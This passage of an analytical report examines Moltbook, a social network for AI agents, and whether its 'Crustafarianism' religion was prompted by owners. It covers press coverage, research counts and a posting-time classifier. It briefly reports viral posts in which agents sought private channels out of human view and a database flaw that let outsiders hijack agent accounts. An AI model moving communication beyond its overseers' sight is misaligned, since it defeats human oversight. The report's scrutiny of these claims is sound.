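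Alexander's argument gives better grounds for suspecting a standing instruction than for suspecting that rk was at the keyboard every day. He notes that the four-hour figure comes from programming tasks and that people dispute how far it applies to anything else. The church also didn't need much sustained effort. Once the website and the script were online, they could go on registering members without further work from Memeothy, and an agent that finds a church in its SOUL.md at every heartbeat will take it up again each time. Alexander allows for this by suggesting that a fixed prompt may have kept some agents working on the same religion.

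The few prompts Alexander found were vague. One owner had told an agent to go viral, and another had asked for something provocative. Neither prompt mentioned religion, so if an agent responded by founding a church, it would have chosen religion on its own, although its owner would still have asked for the kind of post that people like to share. Alexander counted only four people or agents willing to talk about their prompts, and he warned that owners who had given more specific orders might be less willing to do so.

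### What Alexander took to be the agents' own work

In *Best Of Moltbook*, written for Astral Codex Ten in Moltbook's first days, Alexander gives several reasons for thinking that models wrote most of the forum. He asked his own agent to take part, and its comments were much like everyone else's. It later wrote that it had related a philosophical post about memory to its work at the time, debugging files for a game modification. Comments were also arriving too fast for people to have written them all. At 3:30 in the morning, several new submolts were opening each minute, and many of the welcome posts came from different, ordinary-looking agents.

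Alexander could check a few stories against outside evidence. An agent named Emma told a story from the previous year, which other agents doubted because their software had barely existed then. Emma pointed to a Reddit post by its owner. He found the post, which was eight months old and did mention an assistant named Emma. He couldn't tell whether the agent had somehow kept the memory or its owner had suggested the story.

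In his second post he also used quality to judge whether a human was involved. When some agents responded to spam with vague and useless proposals, he took the responses to be genuine because they were so bad, and he suspected a human behind a more pointed one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but if we attribute everything clever to people, we can never credit agents with a clever religion, even if they invent one.

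The speed of posting is stronger evidence of AI authorship, but only for the forum as a whole. A person could not have typed thousands of comments in a night, but could easily have written one founding post or told an AI to write it. Alexander drew the same distinction when he wrote that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated".

### A sermon that began as a prayer reminder

One agent posted religious content although its owner had apparently not asked for any. Ainun Najib, an Indonesian, used his agent to remind his family to pray five times a day and to make animated mathematics videos. On Moltbook the agent, called AI-Noon, began commenting on all sorts of subjects in the manner of a Muslim jurist. When another agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, AI-Noon replied that Islamic law would probably recognise the relationship.

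The prayer schedule is a strong religious cue, so the posts were seeded under this report's definition, though probably by accident. OpenRabbi, another agent on the forum, talked like a rabbi, and Alexander assumed its owner had told it to play one. Najib, by contrast, had given his agent a job, and the religious commentary grew out of that.

Another agent, Eudaemon_0, then took up AI-Noon's distinction between ikhlas (sincerity in worship) and riya (showing off). Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known accounts on the forum, applied the distinction to agents who post for upvotes and soon brought up the two terms everywhere. Alexander guesses that the agents had exchanged messages through an app built by Eudaemon_0's owner, and that the app kept AI-Noon's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, no human told Eudaemon_0 to take an interest in Islamic ethics, but human-built software made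 it hard for the agent to drop the subject.

Eudaemon_0 used a distinction about worship to criticise the forum's voting. This is better evidence of religious ideas spreading between agents than the Church of Molt's membership figures, because the idea changed as it spread, whereas the church's script copied the same text into every file. But it is a single case, and Alexander knew of no other agent that had done anything like it.

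### Truth Terminal

The human role in Truth Terminal, the bot with the mock gospel, is much better known. The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* calls Truth Terminal a human-designed social experiment and contrasts it with the religions on Moltbook, which the article treats as more spontaneous.

The experiment began with the Infinite Backrooms, a website of long conversations between copies of Claude 3 Opus. Andy Ayrey, who lives in New Zealand, started it in early 2024. He set up the scenario and let the models continue without him. The conversations produced a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene shock image from the early web, and Ayrey wrote a paper about it with Claude as co-author. He then took a model from Meta's Llama family, trained it further on logs of his own conversations with AI, including material of this kind, and gave it an account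 on X.

Truth Terminal's training text already contained the gospel before the bot began preaching. Someone who read only the bot's prompts might have found nothing religious in them and concluded that it had invented the faith on its own. Ayrey could also hold back posts before they reached X, so the public may have seen only a selection of what the model wrote. The effect of this selection depends on how many drafts he rejected.

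Money greatly enlarged the audience. In the summer of 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin. In October someone created a token called GOAT, after the gospel, and the bot promoted it. Within weeks the token's nominal value had risen to hundreds of millions of dollars, and many people first heard of the religion as a story about a bot that was making a fortune.

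The Korea Daily's contrast between the two cases may be due largely to how much Ayrey and rk disclosed. Ayrey published conversations and explained how he had made the bot, so everyone can see his part in it. rk, the owner in the Church of Molt case, gave a short statement saying he was asleep. If he published as much as Ayrey did, the two religions might look more alike, or his story might prove true.

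### What tracing a case can and cannot show

A log can show that an owner asked for a religion, but it can hardly rule out such a request, because the owner decides which files to publish. Even a complete set of prompts would not include cues from the training text, as with Truth Terminal, or from another agent's messages, as with Eudaemon_0.

Even if a log showed that rk had told Memeothy to start a religion, finding out how much the instruction contributed would still require giving it to other copies of the model and seeing what they wrote.

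Even a log that confirmed rk's story in every detail would show only that an agent once founded a church while its owner slept. A fresh copy with the same files might do so one time in two or one time in ten thousand.

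## Checks on viral screenshots and news reports

rk's instructions to his agent are private, but outsiders can check other things about a viral post. They can look for it on Moltbook, see which X account confirmed the agent, find out what that person sells, and test whether the site lets a human post under an agent's name. Several people did some of this within about a week of the launch. Other writers then turned their findings into a much broader claim, that humans had made up everything remarkable on the forum.

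### Three screenshots about private messages

The most widely quoted check came from Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Stewart wrote on X that he had looked into the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts that marketed AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* reproduced his post.

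None of the three screenshots was about religion, so Stewart's check is not direct evidence about the Church of Molt. But he found no post matching at least one popular screenshot, which is a good reason to look for the original post before believing any screenshot of an AI sermon.

His results also leave some doubt about the three posts. A post can be missing because somebody forged the screenshot or later deleted the post. A link to an app marketer establishes a motive, but the marketer may have typed the post, told an agent to write it, or merely owned an agent that knew about the app. Eudaemon_0's owner, for example, had built an app for messages between agents. An agent that helps with such a product could bring up private messaging without being told to advertise it.

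Three screenshots is also a small sample. If 37% of all viral Moltbook screenshots were forged or planted, three drawn at random would still all be bad about one time in twenty. Stewart didn't draw his at random either. He examined a subject that sellers of messaging apps had an obvious reason to write about, so the rate for sermons could be quite different.

Stewart told the Associated Press, as Huamani reported, that the forum's content was probably a mixture of human text, AI text, and AI text on a topic that a human had chosen. 9to5Mac went further, concluding that the most viral posts were either human fakes or written by bots that people had deliberately prompted. In *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre*, an ArtReview essay, Santiago Cortes wrote that viral screenshots about religions, among other subjects, led back to people with AI businesses to promote. Stewart had found such people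 behind two posts, both about private messages.

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists two other fakes. In one post, an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. Another described a test that only bots could pass, by clicking a button 10,000 times in under a second. Even so, Platformer thought bots probably wrote much of the forum, partly because there were so many posts.

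### What the open database proved

The security firm Wiz examined the site rather than individual posts. Its report *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsing as ordinary visitors found a database key within minutes, in code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had not set any. Anyone with the key could read the whole database, including the keys that registered agents used to post. They could also edit existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by replacing the title and text of one.

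Wiz's own testing may explain some of the gap between the 17,000 owners it counted and the 1.5 million registered agents. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, about 500,000 agents remain, or 29 per owner instead of 88.

Either ratio is good evidence that the number of agents overstated how many people had joined, but poor evidence about who wrote the posts. An owner with dozens of agents is, if anything, less likely to write for each of them by hand than an owner with one. Wiz called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which could be true even if the bots wrote every word. Wiz had counted accounts rather than prompts, but Fortune (2026) suggested that this finding alone could puncture the mythos around Moltbook, and Santiago Cortes took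 it to confirm that nothing happens there without a prompt.

Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could use it to post whatever they wanted. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), 404 Media's reporters confirmed that the keys were accessible and, with O'Reilly's permission, changed his Moltbook account. Tech Newsday concluded that nobody could know how many recent posts came from agents rather than from strangers who had exploited the flaw.

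People could pose as agents without using the flaw. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* mentions a Wired reporter who did it fairly easily with help from ChatGPT. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes a user on X who published screenshots of himself telling his bot to post a plan to overthrow humanity. Another user "guaranteed" that humans had written most of the top posts, but The Daily Dot pointed out that nobody could verify this.

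These demonstrations prove that a person could have written almost any post on Moltbook, but they don't show who wrote anything other than the test posts. Stronger evidence of who wrote another post would be a server log showing where the command to publish it came from, the owner's session log, or a confession with details that only the writer could know. Researchers have also tried to infer human involvement statistically from the timing of an agent's posts.

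The database flaw matters little for the Church of Molt. Memeothy's founding post went up about 52 hours before Moltbook blocked outsiders from editing posts, so a stranger could in principle have written or altered it. But rk publicly presented the religion as his own agent's work, so a stranger probably didn't write it. The main doubt is about what rk himself did, and he didn't need the flaw to instruct his agent.

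### "AI theater" and its headlines

In early February, MIT Technology Review published an article that called Moltbook "AI theater". The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes its central passage in *On Moltbook* (2026). The article said that, as many people had pointed out, "a lot of the viral comments" came from people posing as bots. It added that people were directing even the posts that bots wrote, which it called "more puppetry than autonomy".

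This finding is more limited than many readers took it to be. The passage uses the phrase "a lot" without a count or percentage, credits the observation to other people, and accepts that bots wrote some of the posts. The article's strongest statement came from Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that develops agent systems, who said that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction". That fairly describes setting up an agent, but it is too strong as a claim about every post, because the heartbeat can make an agent post while its owner is doing something else.

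The magazine was more definite about a post calling for private spaces where humans couldn't observe the agents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had shared screenshots of it. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) quotes the magazine as saying the post "was written by a human pretending to be a bot".

It is less clear who that human was. Complex reports that a man named Peter Girnus claimed on X to have written the manifesto in 20 minutes, but presents this only as his claim. Platformer also calls Karpathy's screenshots fake, and says that several posts about private communication appear to have promoted commercial services. If Girnus wrote the post as a hoax, it may not have been an advertisement. His confession needs checking as much as rk's denial does, because a story about fooling a famous AI researcher in 20 minutes would also attract attention.

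Several Indian news sites then retold MIT Technology Review's article in stronger terms. Business Today said in its headline that the viral posts "were human-written, not AI", although the original article had said this about "a lot" of them, not all. The Business Today story also quoted Gaurav Sen, who runs the company InterviewReady and had written on X that MIT Technology Review had confirmed that posts on Moltbook were fake.

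NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots, Turn Out To Be Fake* dropped the word "viral" from its headline. A summary below the headline said the platform "had mostly human posts", a claim about the whole forum that the magazine's passage doesn't support. The summary, which NDTV labels as AI-generated, also dates Moltbook's launch to January 2024, two years too early.

NDTV Profit's headline was *Remember The AGI-Style, Social Network For Bots? Turns Out It Was Fake*, but the article acknowledged that the platform was real and that bots did post. Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*, in Business Standard, stayed closer to the original, attributing "some of the most dramatic" posts to humans.

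Proving that a post is fake does not settle whether models write similar posts when nobody asks them to. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that an agent instructed only to post something on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés, because its training text includes Reddit and science fiction. If he is right, a person who forges a post about AI consciousness may be imitating what agents already write.

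### How the Crustafarianism story spread

Press coverage of Crustafarianism begins with rk's thread on X, dated 30 January. Refresher's *Chatbots Have Created Their Own Religion* reproduces the thread's opening, in which rk wrote that he had given his agent access to a social network for AI and that "it designed a whole faith". These lines leave out what else he had told the agent to do.

News sites soon supplied that missing detail. BitcoinEthereumNews' *AI Agents Launched a Social Network and Spawned a Digital Religion Overnight* (2026), which the crypto exchange MEXC carried on 31 January, described a faith "built without direct human prompting", though its next point said that an agent had "allegedly" created the religion autonomously. The key points of BitDegree's *AI Agents Create Lobster-Themed Faith Without Human Input* omit that caution and credit one AI with a website, scriptures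 and 43 prophets, all "without human direction or input". The number 43 comes from rk, so BitDegree was repeating an interested party's account as fact.

A second version of the story came from Forbes columnist John Koetsier, who summarised his article on his own site in *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism, On An Agent-Only Social Network*. He wrote that more than 100,000 agents were talking to each other "with minimal human oversight" and that the religion had emerged from their conversations. The agent he named was RenBot, the author of the Book of Molt, rather than rk's Memeothy. RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026) repeated much the same account on 2 February.

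The agent's name is a clue to a retelling's source. Articles that mention 43 prophets probably go back to rk's thread, and articles about RenBot probably go back to Koetsier or the Book of Molt. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* names RenBot as the founder. So two articles that seem to confirm each other may be repeating one source or describing the work of two different agents.

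BreezyScroll's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion on a Bot-Only Social Network, Moltbook* also follows the RenBot version, but describes no oversight rather than minimal oversight. It reports that the religion arose "without human prompts, instructions, or moderation" and that no human had asked for one. It gives no source for either statement. The Sunday Guardian used the heading "A Religion Without Humans" and said the faith evolved naturally from the agents' conversations.

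Large news organisations mostly avoided saying that nobody had prompted the religion, but several still presented the agents as its founders. NPR (2026) said on 4 February that some bots "have formed a new religion", soon after explaining that people give their bots personalities through prompts. The Independent made the same claim in its headline, *AI agents create new religion and plot to overthrow humans*, but noted in its summary that some humans were posing as AI.

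Other outlets made it clearer whose claim they were reporting. Ynet's *AI agents given social network to manage* said in its headline that the agents had turned the network into a religion, but its text attributed the claim that they acted independently to "users". Platformer credited "one person's agent", which at least told readers that the agent had an owner. Sharma wrote that one agent "claimed" to have created the religion.

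Engadget warned that nobody really knew how much human creators were influencing the conversations. Refresher presented rk's thread alongside the view of Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, who thought that bots probably wouldn't have created a religion entirely on their own. Both cautions are reasonable, but neither corrects a specific error in rk's account. No journalist could do that without his prompts and logs.

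People kept repeating the religion story despite doubts about Moltbook in general. A month after MIT Technology Review's article, Roy (2026), in *Moltbook: AI Bots Are Creating Their Own Religion*, posted on the site Human or Not on 8 March, still attributed Crustafarianism to agents talking to each other "with minimal human involvement". The Korea Daily generalised further from one agent's post, reporting that founding a religion was one of the first things "the AIs" did on the forum.

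These articles are examples, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often the press reported the religion as unprompted. That would take a systematic count of the coverage, including articles that mentioned Moltbook but not the religion.

The CRUST token's description cited coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian as a credential. Such coverage shows that journalists found the religion interesting. It doesn't show that they had checked who invented it or endorsed the token, though a buyer could easily assume they had done both.

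### Who gained from the attention

People with different aims benefited from the same posts. An owner whose agent becomes famous gets an audience for the price of running a program. The forum's founder, Matt Schlicht, also needed visitors. According to NPR, he wrote on X that the agents were creating a civilization. Six weeks after the launch, Meta agreed to buy the site.

Token sellers could profit even faster. The Week, citing Axios, reported that a joke currency called MOLT rose by more than 1,800% in the 24 hours before the first Saturday after the launch. The rally grew after Marc Andreessen, who had earlier sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal, followed Moltbook's account. Holders of such a token gain from any strange story about the forum and have little reason to ask whether an agent or its owner thought of it. Crypto sites were also among the first to publish the Crustafarianism story,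 so it quickly reached people who might buy a related coin.

Messaging companies had a narrower interest. A post in which agents ask for private channels advertises the products of anyone who sells them, and it works better if readers believe the agents came up with the idea themselves. The economist Alex Imas told DW that "a few posts" were directly linked to people trying to market specific products. His claim is much smaller than the one in ArtReview and fits Stewart's evidence better.

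Editors can profit from both publishing astonishing claims and debunking them. The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* mentioned both a "total purge" of humanity and some experts' view that the site was a hoax. Fortune published the two separately. On 3 February, it ran its AI editor's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), which criticised the breathless coverage of the forum. Three days later, it ran the Associated Press story under a headline about agents starting a religion and plotting to overthrow humans.

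Debunkers have incentives too. Wiz sells cloud security, and its report on Moltbook ends with customer testimonials and an invitation to book a demonstration. This may help explain why a report about a misconfigured database opened with the humans behind the "not-so-autonomous AI network". It is no reason to reject the findings, especially since O'Reilly found the same flaw.

Kahn's comparison with 2017 shows how long a misleading story can last. Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech had trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to keep to English and drifted into a shorthand of their own. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they adjusted the experiment. Newspapers reported instead that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language, and many suggested it had acted out of fear.

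Dhruv Batra, one of those researchers, told Kahn that today's models had no doubt read the coverage of his experiment, and that this may be one reason why agents on Moltbook write about secret languages. He called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". The same could happen with Crustafarianism. The web now includes many articles about agents founding a lobster church, and a future model that invents a similar church without being asked may have learned the idea from them.

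## How much of the output is religious: counts of whole platforms

Reporters wrote about Moltbook posts that people had already noticed, so their coverage can't show how common religious posts were. Several research groups have tried to measure this using the forum's programming interface, which lets anyone download posts in bulk. For most of the forum's first two weeks, they found that about 0.1% to 4% of posts were religious, depending largely on what they counted as religious.

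### Fifty religious submolts

Zhang and colleagues used an archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, made by 27,269 agents in 3,790 submolts from 28 January to 5 February 2026. Fifty of the submolts, about 1.3%, concerned religion. The Crustafarianism submolt had 153 posts, about 0.1% of all posts, and 51 subscribers. The church claimed 64 prophets by the end of its first day, so some of them apparently didn't subscribe to its submolt.

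The faith did grow in other ways, though it is unclear whether humans or agents made the additions. The paper describes a doctrine of consciousness as moulting, a hope of surviving through backups of SOUL.md, and a lobster god named Lorb, who does not appear in the five tenets on the church's website.

Zhang and colleagues also searched all posts and comments for words typical of various themes. Religion had 19,988 mentions, while governance and the economy each had about five times as many (99,952 and 99,379). Of the eight themes in the paper's main comparison, only humour and culture had fewer mentions than religion, with 8,849.

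One text can account for several mentions. A long sermon may contain several religious words, and a post about who should lead a church may count towards both religion and governance. The eight themes have 496,840 mentions in total, more than the 483,065 posts and comments in the archive, so some texts must count more than once. Even if every religious mention came from a different text, only 4.1% of posts and comments would contain one, and many of those might use a religious word only in passing.

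### Did religion "emerge organically"?

The paper says that religion "emerges organically" on the forum. To show this, the researchers would need evidence that the agents' owners hadn't asked for it, but the archive doesn't include the owners' prompts or SOUL.md files. The paper also assumes that humans can't post directly, although anyone with an agent's key could.

Some of the paper's other results make the claim doubtful. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that owners run most agents interactively, instead of leaving them to work in the background. A simpler possible explanation is that many agents run on laptops and stop when their owners close the laptops at night.

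Of the agents, 13.7% showed signs of coordination, including 141 accounts with numbered names beginning "coalition_node". One person who owned that many accounts could use them to found a church, write its scripture and praise it in the comments, and a simple count would treat the accounts as 141 separate believers.

The number of religious submolts is also weak evidence of religious communities. Of all submolts, 47.3% died within an hour of being created. If the religious ones died at the same rate, about 24 of the 50 did not last an hour. A program called AmeliaBot automatically reserved 30.1% of all submolts, so a submolt with a religious name may be only a reserved name.

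None of these results refutes the paper's claim, because the paper doesn't report posting hours, coordination or lifespans separately for religious content. The paper leaves open whether agents share beliefs or only reproduce patterns from their training data. It doesn't consider a third explanation, that owners asked for the posts, even though it interprets the posting hours as evidence that owners were closely involved.

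### Prayers, churches and two explanations

For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts from 28 January to 8 February. They used software that groups posts by similarity, so they didn't have to choose topics in advance. It found 118 topics and left 64.6% of the posts unassigned.

Several of the topics were religious. The typical words of one were "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen", and those of another were "robotheism, church, covenant, corrigibility". (Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it.) The paper calls all of this Crustafarianism, but neither list mentions a shell or a lobster, so some of it may belong to other faiths. None of the religious topics was among the ten largest, so each had at most 133 posts, or 0.7% of the total.

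Price and colleagues offer two explanations for the religious language and say that both may be true. Prompts may have given agents a template for it, or the agents may have converged on it through some form of coordination. The Church of Molt's joining script is an example of a template, and Eudaemon_0's borrowed Islamic terms may be an example of coordination. Price and colleagues don't try to measure how much each process contributed, because public posts don't show how much humans prompted the agents and how much the agents acted on their own.

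The researchers also tracked 26 religious words, including "crustafarian", "faith" and "sacred". The share of posts containing at least one of them fell from 14.3% on 29 January to 3.52% by 8 February, and the share of comments fell from 13.7% to 4.7%. Price and colleagues advise readers to trust the direction of change more than the levels, since such lists also match ordinary language.

The figure for 29 January may also rest on very few posts. Four posts out of 28 would give 14.3%, and one out of 28 would give the 3.57% that the paper reports for cryptocurrency on the same day. If the sample was that small, the true religious share could have been between about 6% and 31%. The forum was also growing quickly, so a falling share doesn't mean that agents wrote fewer religious posts.

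The same dataset suggests that owners were often nearby when their agents posted. Half of the accounts made their last visible post or comment within 2.48 minutes of their first, and 59.2% did so within an hour. Until 5 February, the heartbeat left at least four hours between visits, so these accounts show no sign of returning on their own. They probably wrote everything soon after their owners set them up, which is also when an owner is most likely to try out a prompt.

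Missing data must exaggerate this pattern somewhat. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) used a dataset of 122,438 posts by 4 February, about six times as many as Price and colleagues had by 8 February. Some accounts that seem to stop posting after two minutes may have later posts that are missing from the smaller dataset, and accounts that joined near the end had little time to post again.

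### Churches without conversations

Members of a religion usually talk to each other about it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the platform's first three and a half days and reports little conversation of any kind. No one replied to 93.5% of comments, and 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates. Seven texts, including advertisements for a Trump-themed coin, made up 16.1% of messages.

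Later data show the same pattern. Price and colleagues found that only about 1% of the links between commenters and the authors they commented on were mutual. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, the quarter of agents with the most language about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than the quarter just below them. Fifty comments on a Moltbook sermon therefore probably came from passers-by rather than a congregation, with some of them pasting the same text under every post.

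Lin, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Silicon-Based Societies*, studied how agents divided the forum into submolts. They downloaded 12,758 submolt descriptions on 30 January, then removed 279 that were blank and 8,317 whose text appeared more than three times. Software sorted the remaining 4,162 into eight groups, none of which was about religion: food and drink, gaming, speculative technology, cooperation between agents, academic subjects, finance, countries and politics, and automated noise.

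This is limited evidence that religion was rare. The eight groups contain 520 descriptions on average. If 1.3% of all the descriptions were religious, as in the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, that would be about 55, too few to form their own group. The data also come from the day after the Church of Molt's founding. Lin and colleagues warn that people may have written some of the descriptions, and that owners' files and the model companies' training influence the rest.

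### What agents wrote and what rose

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 44,376 posts from before 1 February by main purpose. Socialising was the largest category, at 32.4%. Abstract viewpoints on subjects such as power and aesthetics made up 20.3%, technology 11.8% and agents' reflections on their own identity 11.1%. There was no category for religion, so a sermon could have been counted under viewpoints, identity or promotion.

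In the forum's first days, the most upvoted post described a coding task, according to Scott Alexander's selection for Astral Codex Ten. By the end of January, grander posts had overtaken it. Jiang and colleagues list the ten most upvoted posts, with Shellraiser's message first. Three were about an agent that called itself King Molt, and several promoted tokens. Two titles had religious overtones, "The Sufficiently Advanced AGI and the Mentality of Gods" and "The good Samaritan was not popular", but none of the ten titles mentioned Crustafarianism.

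The Church of Molt got into the newspapers without topping the forum's vote. The people who chose screenshots and stories seem to have liked it more than the voters did. The votes may not reflect the agents' preferences, though, since Shellraiser's post had about 25 votes for every agent that had posted or created a submolt by the end of January.

Arriving early also helped agents get upvotes. Price and colleagues divided agents into four equal groups by the time of their first post. Agents in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and those in the latest received 1.9. A few very high scores inflate the first average, but the medians were also far apart, at 21 and 1. Early agents had more time to collect votes and fewer competitors. Memeothy announced its church on the forum's second day, so it would have had this advantage whatever it wrote about.

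The feed gives agents a skewed impression of the forum as well. Price and colleagues quote an agent called SHMOLTY, which wrote on 2 February that the choice seemed to be "declare yourself god" or "write something real". Most posts that week did neither, but an agent reading the top of the feed would see little sign of that.

None of these studies reports the average number of upvotes for religious posts, and none of the datasets records what people shared outside Moltbook, so they can't be used to estimate k, the sharing advantage in the selection formula. To estimate k, someone would have to collect a large set of shared screenshots, label them by topic and compare the proportion that are religious with the proportion on Moltbook.

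### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates of religion on Moltbook measure different things:

| What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the Crustafarianism submolt | 0.1% of posts | Zhang and colleagues |
| Keywords for Crustafarianism, before the shutdown of 31 January | 0.51% of content | Li |
| Submolts about religion | 1.3% of submolts | Zhang and colleagues |
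| Any of 26 religious words, on 8 February | 3.52% of posts | Price and colleagues |
| Religious keywords, if each came from a different text | 4.1% of posts and comments | Zhang and colleagues |

Counting the posts in one submolt gives too low a figure, because most agents post in "general" whatever their subject. Keyword counts tend to be too high, because they include jokes and metaphors. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reproduces a post that calls bread, olive oil and salt "the holy trinity of flavor", which a search for "holy" would count as religious. The word "soul" is even less reliable on Moltbook, where agents use it whenever they discuss the file SOUL.md. Holtz included "soul" in a list of identity words, along with "think" and "feel", and found at least one word from the list in 68.1% of distinct messages.

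Even a fairly accurate word list can greatly exaggerate a rare topic. If 0.5% of posts are religious, a list that catches all of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the others would flag about 3.5% of all posts, almost the same as the figure for 8 February. About six in seven of the flagged posts would have nothing to do with religion. The 3% error rate is hypothetical, but the example shows that the estimates of 0.5% and 3.5% needn't contradict each other.

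Word lists also miss religious posts. An English list won't find a sermon written in Chinese, and the largest topic that Price and colleagues found consisted of 644 posts in Chinese. They also found 116 posts made up entirely of lobster emojis in a submolt called crab-rave, and it is hard to tell whether any of these were acts of worship.

Spam inflates the total number of posts, which makes the religious share look smaller. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers 2.19 million posts up to 29 March, 62.8% of which were commands for creating or managing crypto tokens. On 9 February, the busiest day, such commands made up 356,484 of 371,221 posts. If agents had published 100 sermons that day, the sermons would have been 0.03% of all posts but 0.7% of the posts that weren't token commands. But Crustafarianism would still be rare after correcting for spam. Even if 62.8% of the posts in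 the earlier archive had been token commands, the 153 posts in the Crustafarianism submolt would have made up only 0.3% of the rest.

The same paper set the token commands aside and sorted the remaining 815,735 posts with text into 300 topics. Consciousness, identity and memory accounted for 7.4% of these posts. The paper mentions religion only among the varied remaining topics, along with food, sport and quantum physics. Each topic contained between 574 and 5,296 posts, so a single religious topic would make up 0.07% to 0.65% of these posts, though religion could have filled more than one topic.

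A count of posts also doesn't show how many independent authors wrote them. *Mind Viruses* found that one agent was behind most of the posts about Crustafarianism, although some activity continued after that agent slowed down. Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 nearly identical posts from one agent, about 10% of their data. If those posts had been prayers, a single agent would have made about 10% of Moltbook's early output religious.

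Copied comments can also inflate keyword counts. In the archive used by Zhang and colleagues, one contemplative text associated with an agent called botcrong appears 10,637 times. If that text contained just one word from the religious list, its copies would account for more than half of the 19,988 mentions counted as religious.

Reading posts would avoid most of these problems, but a small random sample isn't enough for a rare topic. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 381 posts by hand. If 0.5% of posts were religious, a sample that size would contain about two, and roughly one sample in seven would contain none. A more efficient method would be to remove duplicates, run a broad keyword search, read a few hundred of the posts it flags, and then check a sample of the rest for religious posts it missed. Researchers should also report how many agents wrote the religious posts and, if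 possible, how many owners those agents had.

### What a count can establish

Despite these errors, the counts agree well enough to show that religion was not a leading subject on Moltbook. Posts that preached or organised an AI religion probably made up around 1% of the total or less. Religious words appeared more often, perhaps in several percent of posts, and possibly in more during the first days, when the forum was tiny.

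However, the Church of Molt appeared when few agents were active. Jiang and colleagues report that only 217 agents had posted or created a submolt by the start of 30 January. If one agent in 10,000 founds a religion without a prompt, as in the earlier example, the chance that the first 217 include at least one founder is about 2%.

This suggests that the first agents were much more likely to found religions than one in 10,000, or that somebody prompted this one. Both are plausible. The first owners were enthusiasts, and many of them must have tried strange instructions. But their agents were also writing on a nearly empty forum, with little to discuss except themselves. The 2% figure also overstates how surprising the event was, because other oddities would have made headlines. If there were 20 such oddities, each with a one in 10,000 chance per agent, the chance of seeing at least one among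 217 agents would be about 35%.

A larger dataset wouldn't resolve this. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers two months of posts and still can't determine which agents acted on their own, which followed a person's directions and which a person operated directly. The archives can supply a name, a time and the text for Memeothy's founding post, but all three could be the same whether or not rk had asked for a church before he went to bed.

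## Telling prompted posts from scheduled ones

The public archives don't include owners' instructions, but they record when each agent posted. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used these times to estimate which agents ran on their own schedule and which had a person prompting them. Li concluded that the stories that made Moltbook famous, including Crustafarianism, were "overwhelmingly human-driven". That may be true, but the timing of the posts is weak evidence for it.

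### From posting times to a score

Until 5 February, the heartbeat left at least four hours between an agent's visits to Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent that posts only on these visits should post at fairly even intervals, while requests from its owner, which can come at any time, should make the intervals uneven.

To measure this, Li put each agent's posts in order of time and worked out the gaps between them. Comments didn't count, because an agent can answer immediately when another agent mentions it, and such a reply reveals nothing about the owner. Li also dropped gaps of less than a second, to exclude duplicate submissions. The score is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

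CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose that two agents each post six times in 20 hours:

| | Gaps in hours | Mean gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Agent B | 0.2, 0.3, 12, 0.5, 7 | 4 | 4.76 | 1.19 |

Both agents post every four hours on average, so you couldn't tell them apart by counting posts. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. Agent A would count as autonomous and Agent B as human-influenced.

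### What Li found

The paper's 12 February 2026 version covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Li required at least five posts for a score, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The other 82% have no score, so the human-influenced group is a majority of the classified agents but only about 10% of all agents in the data.

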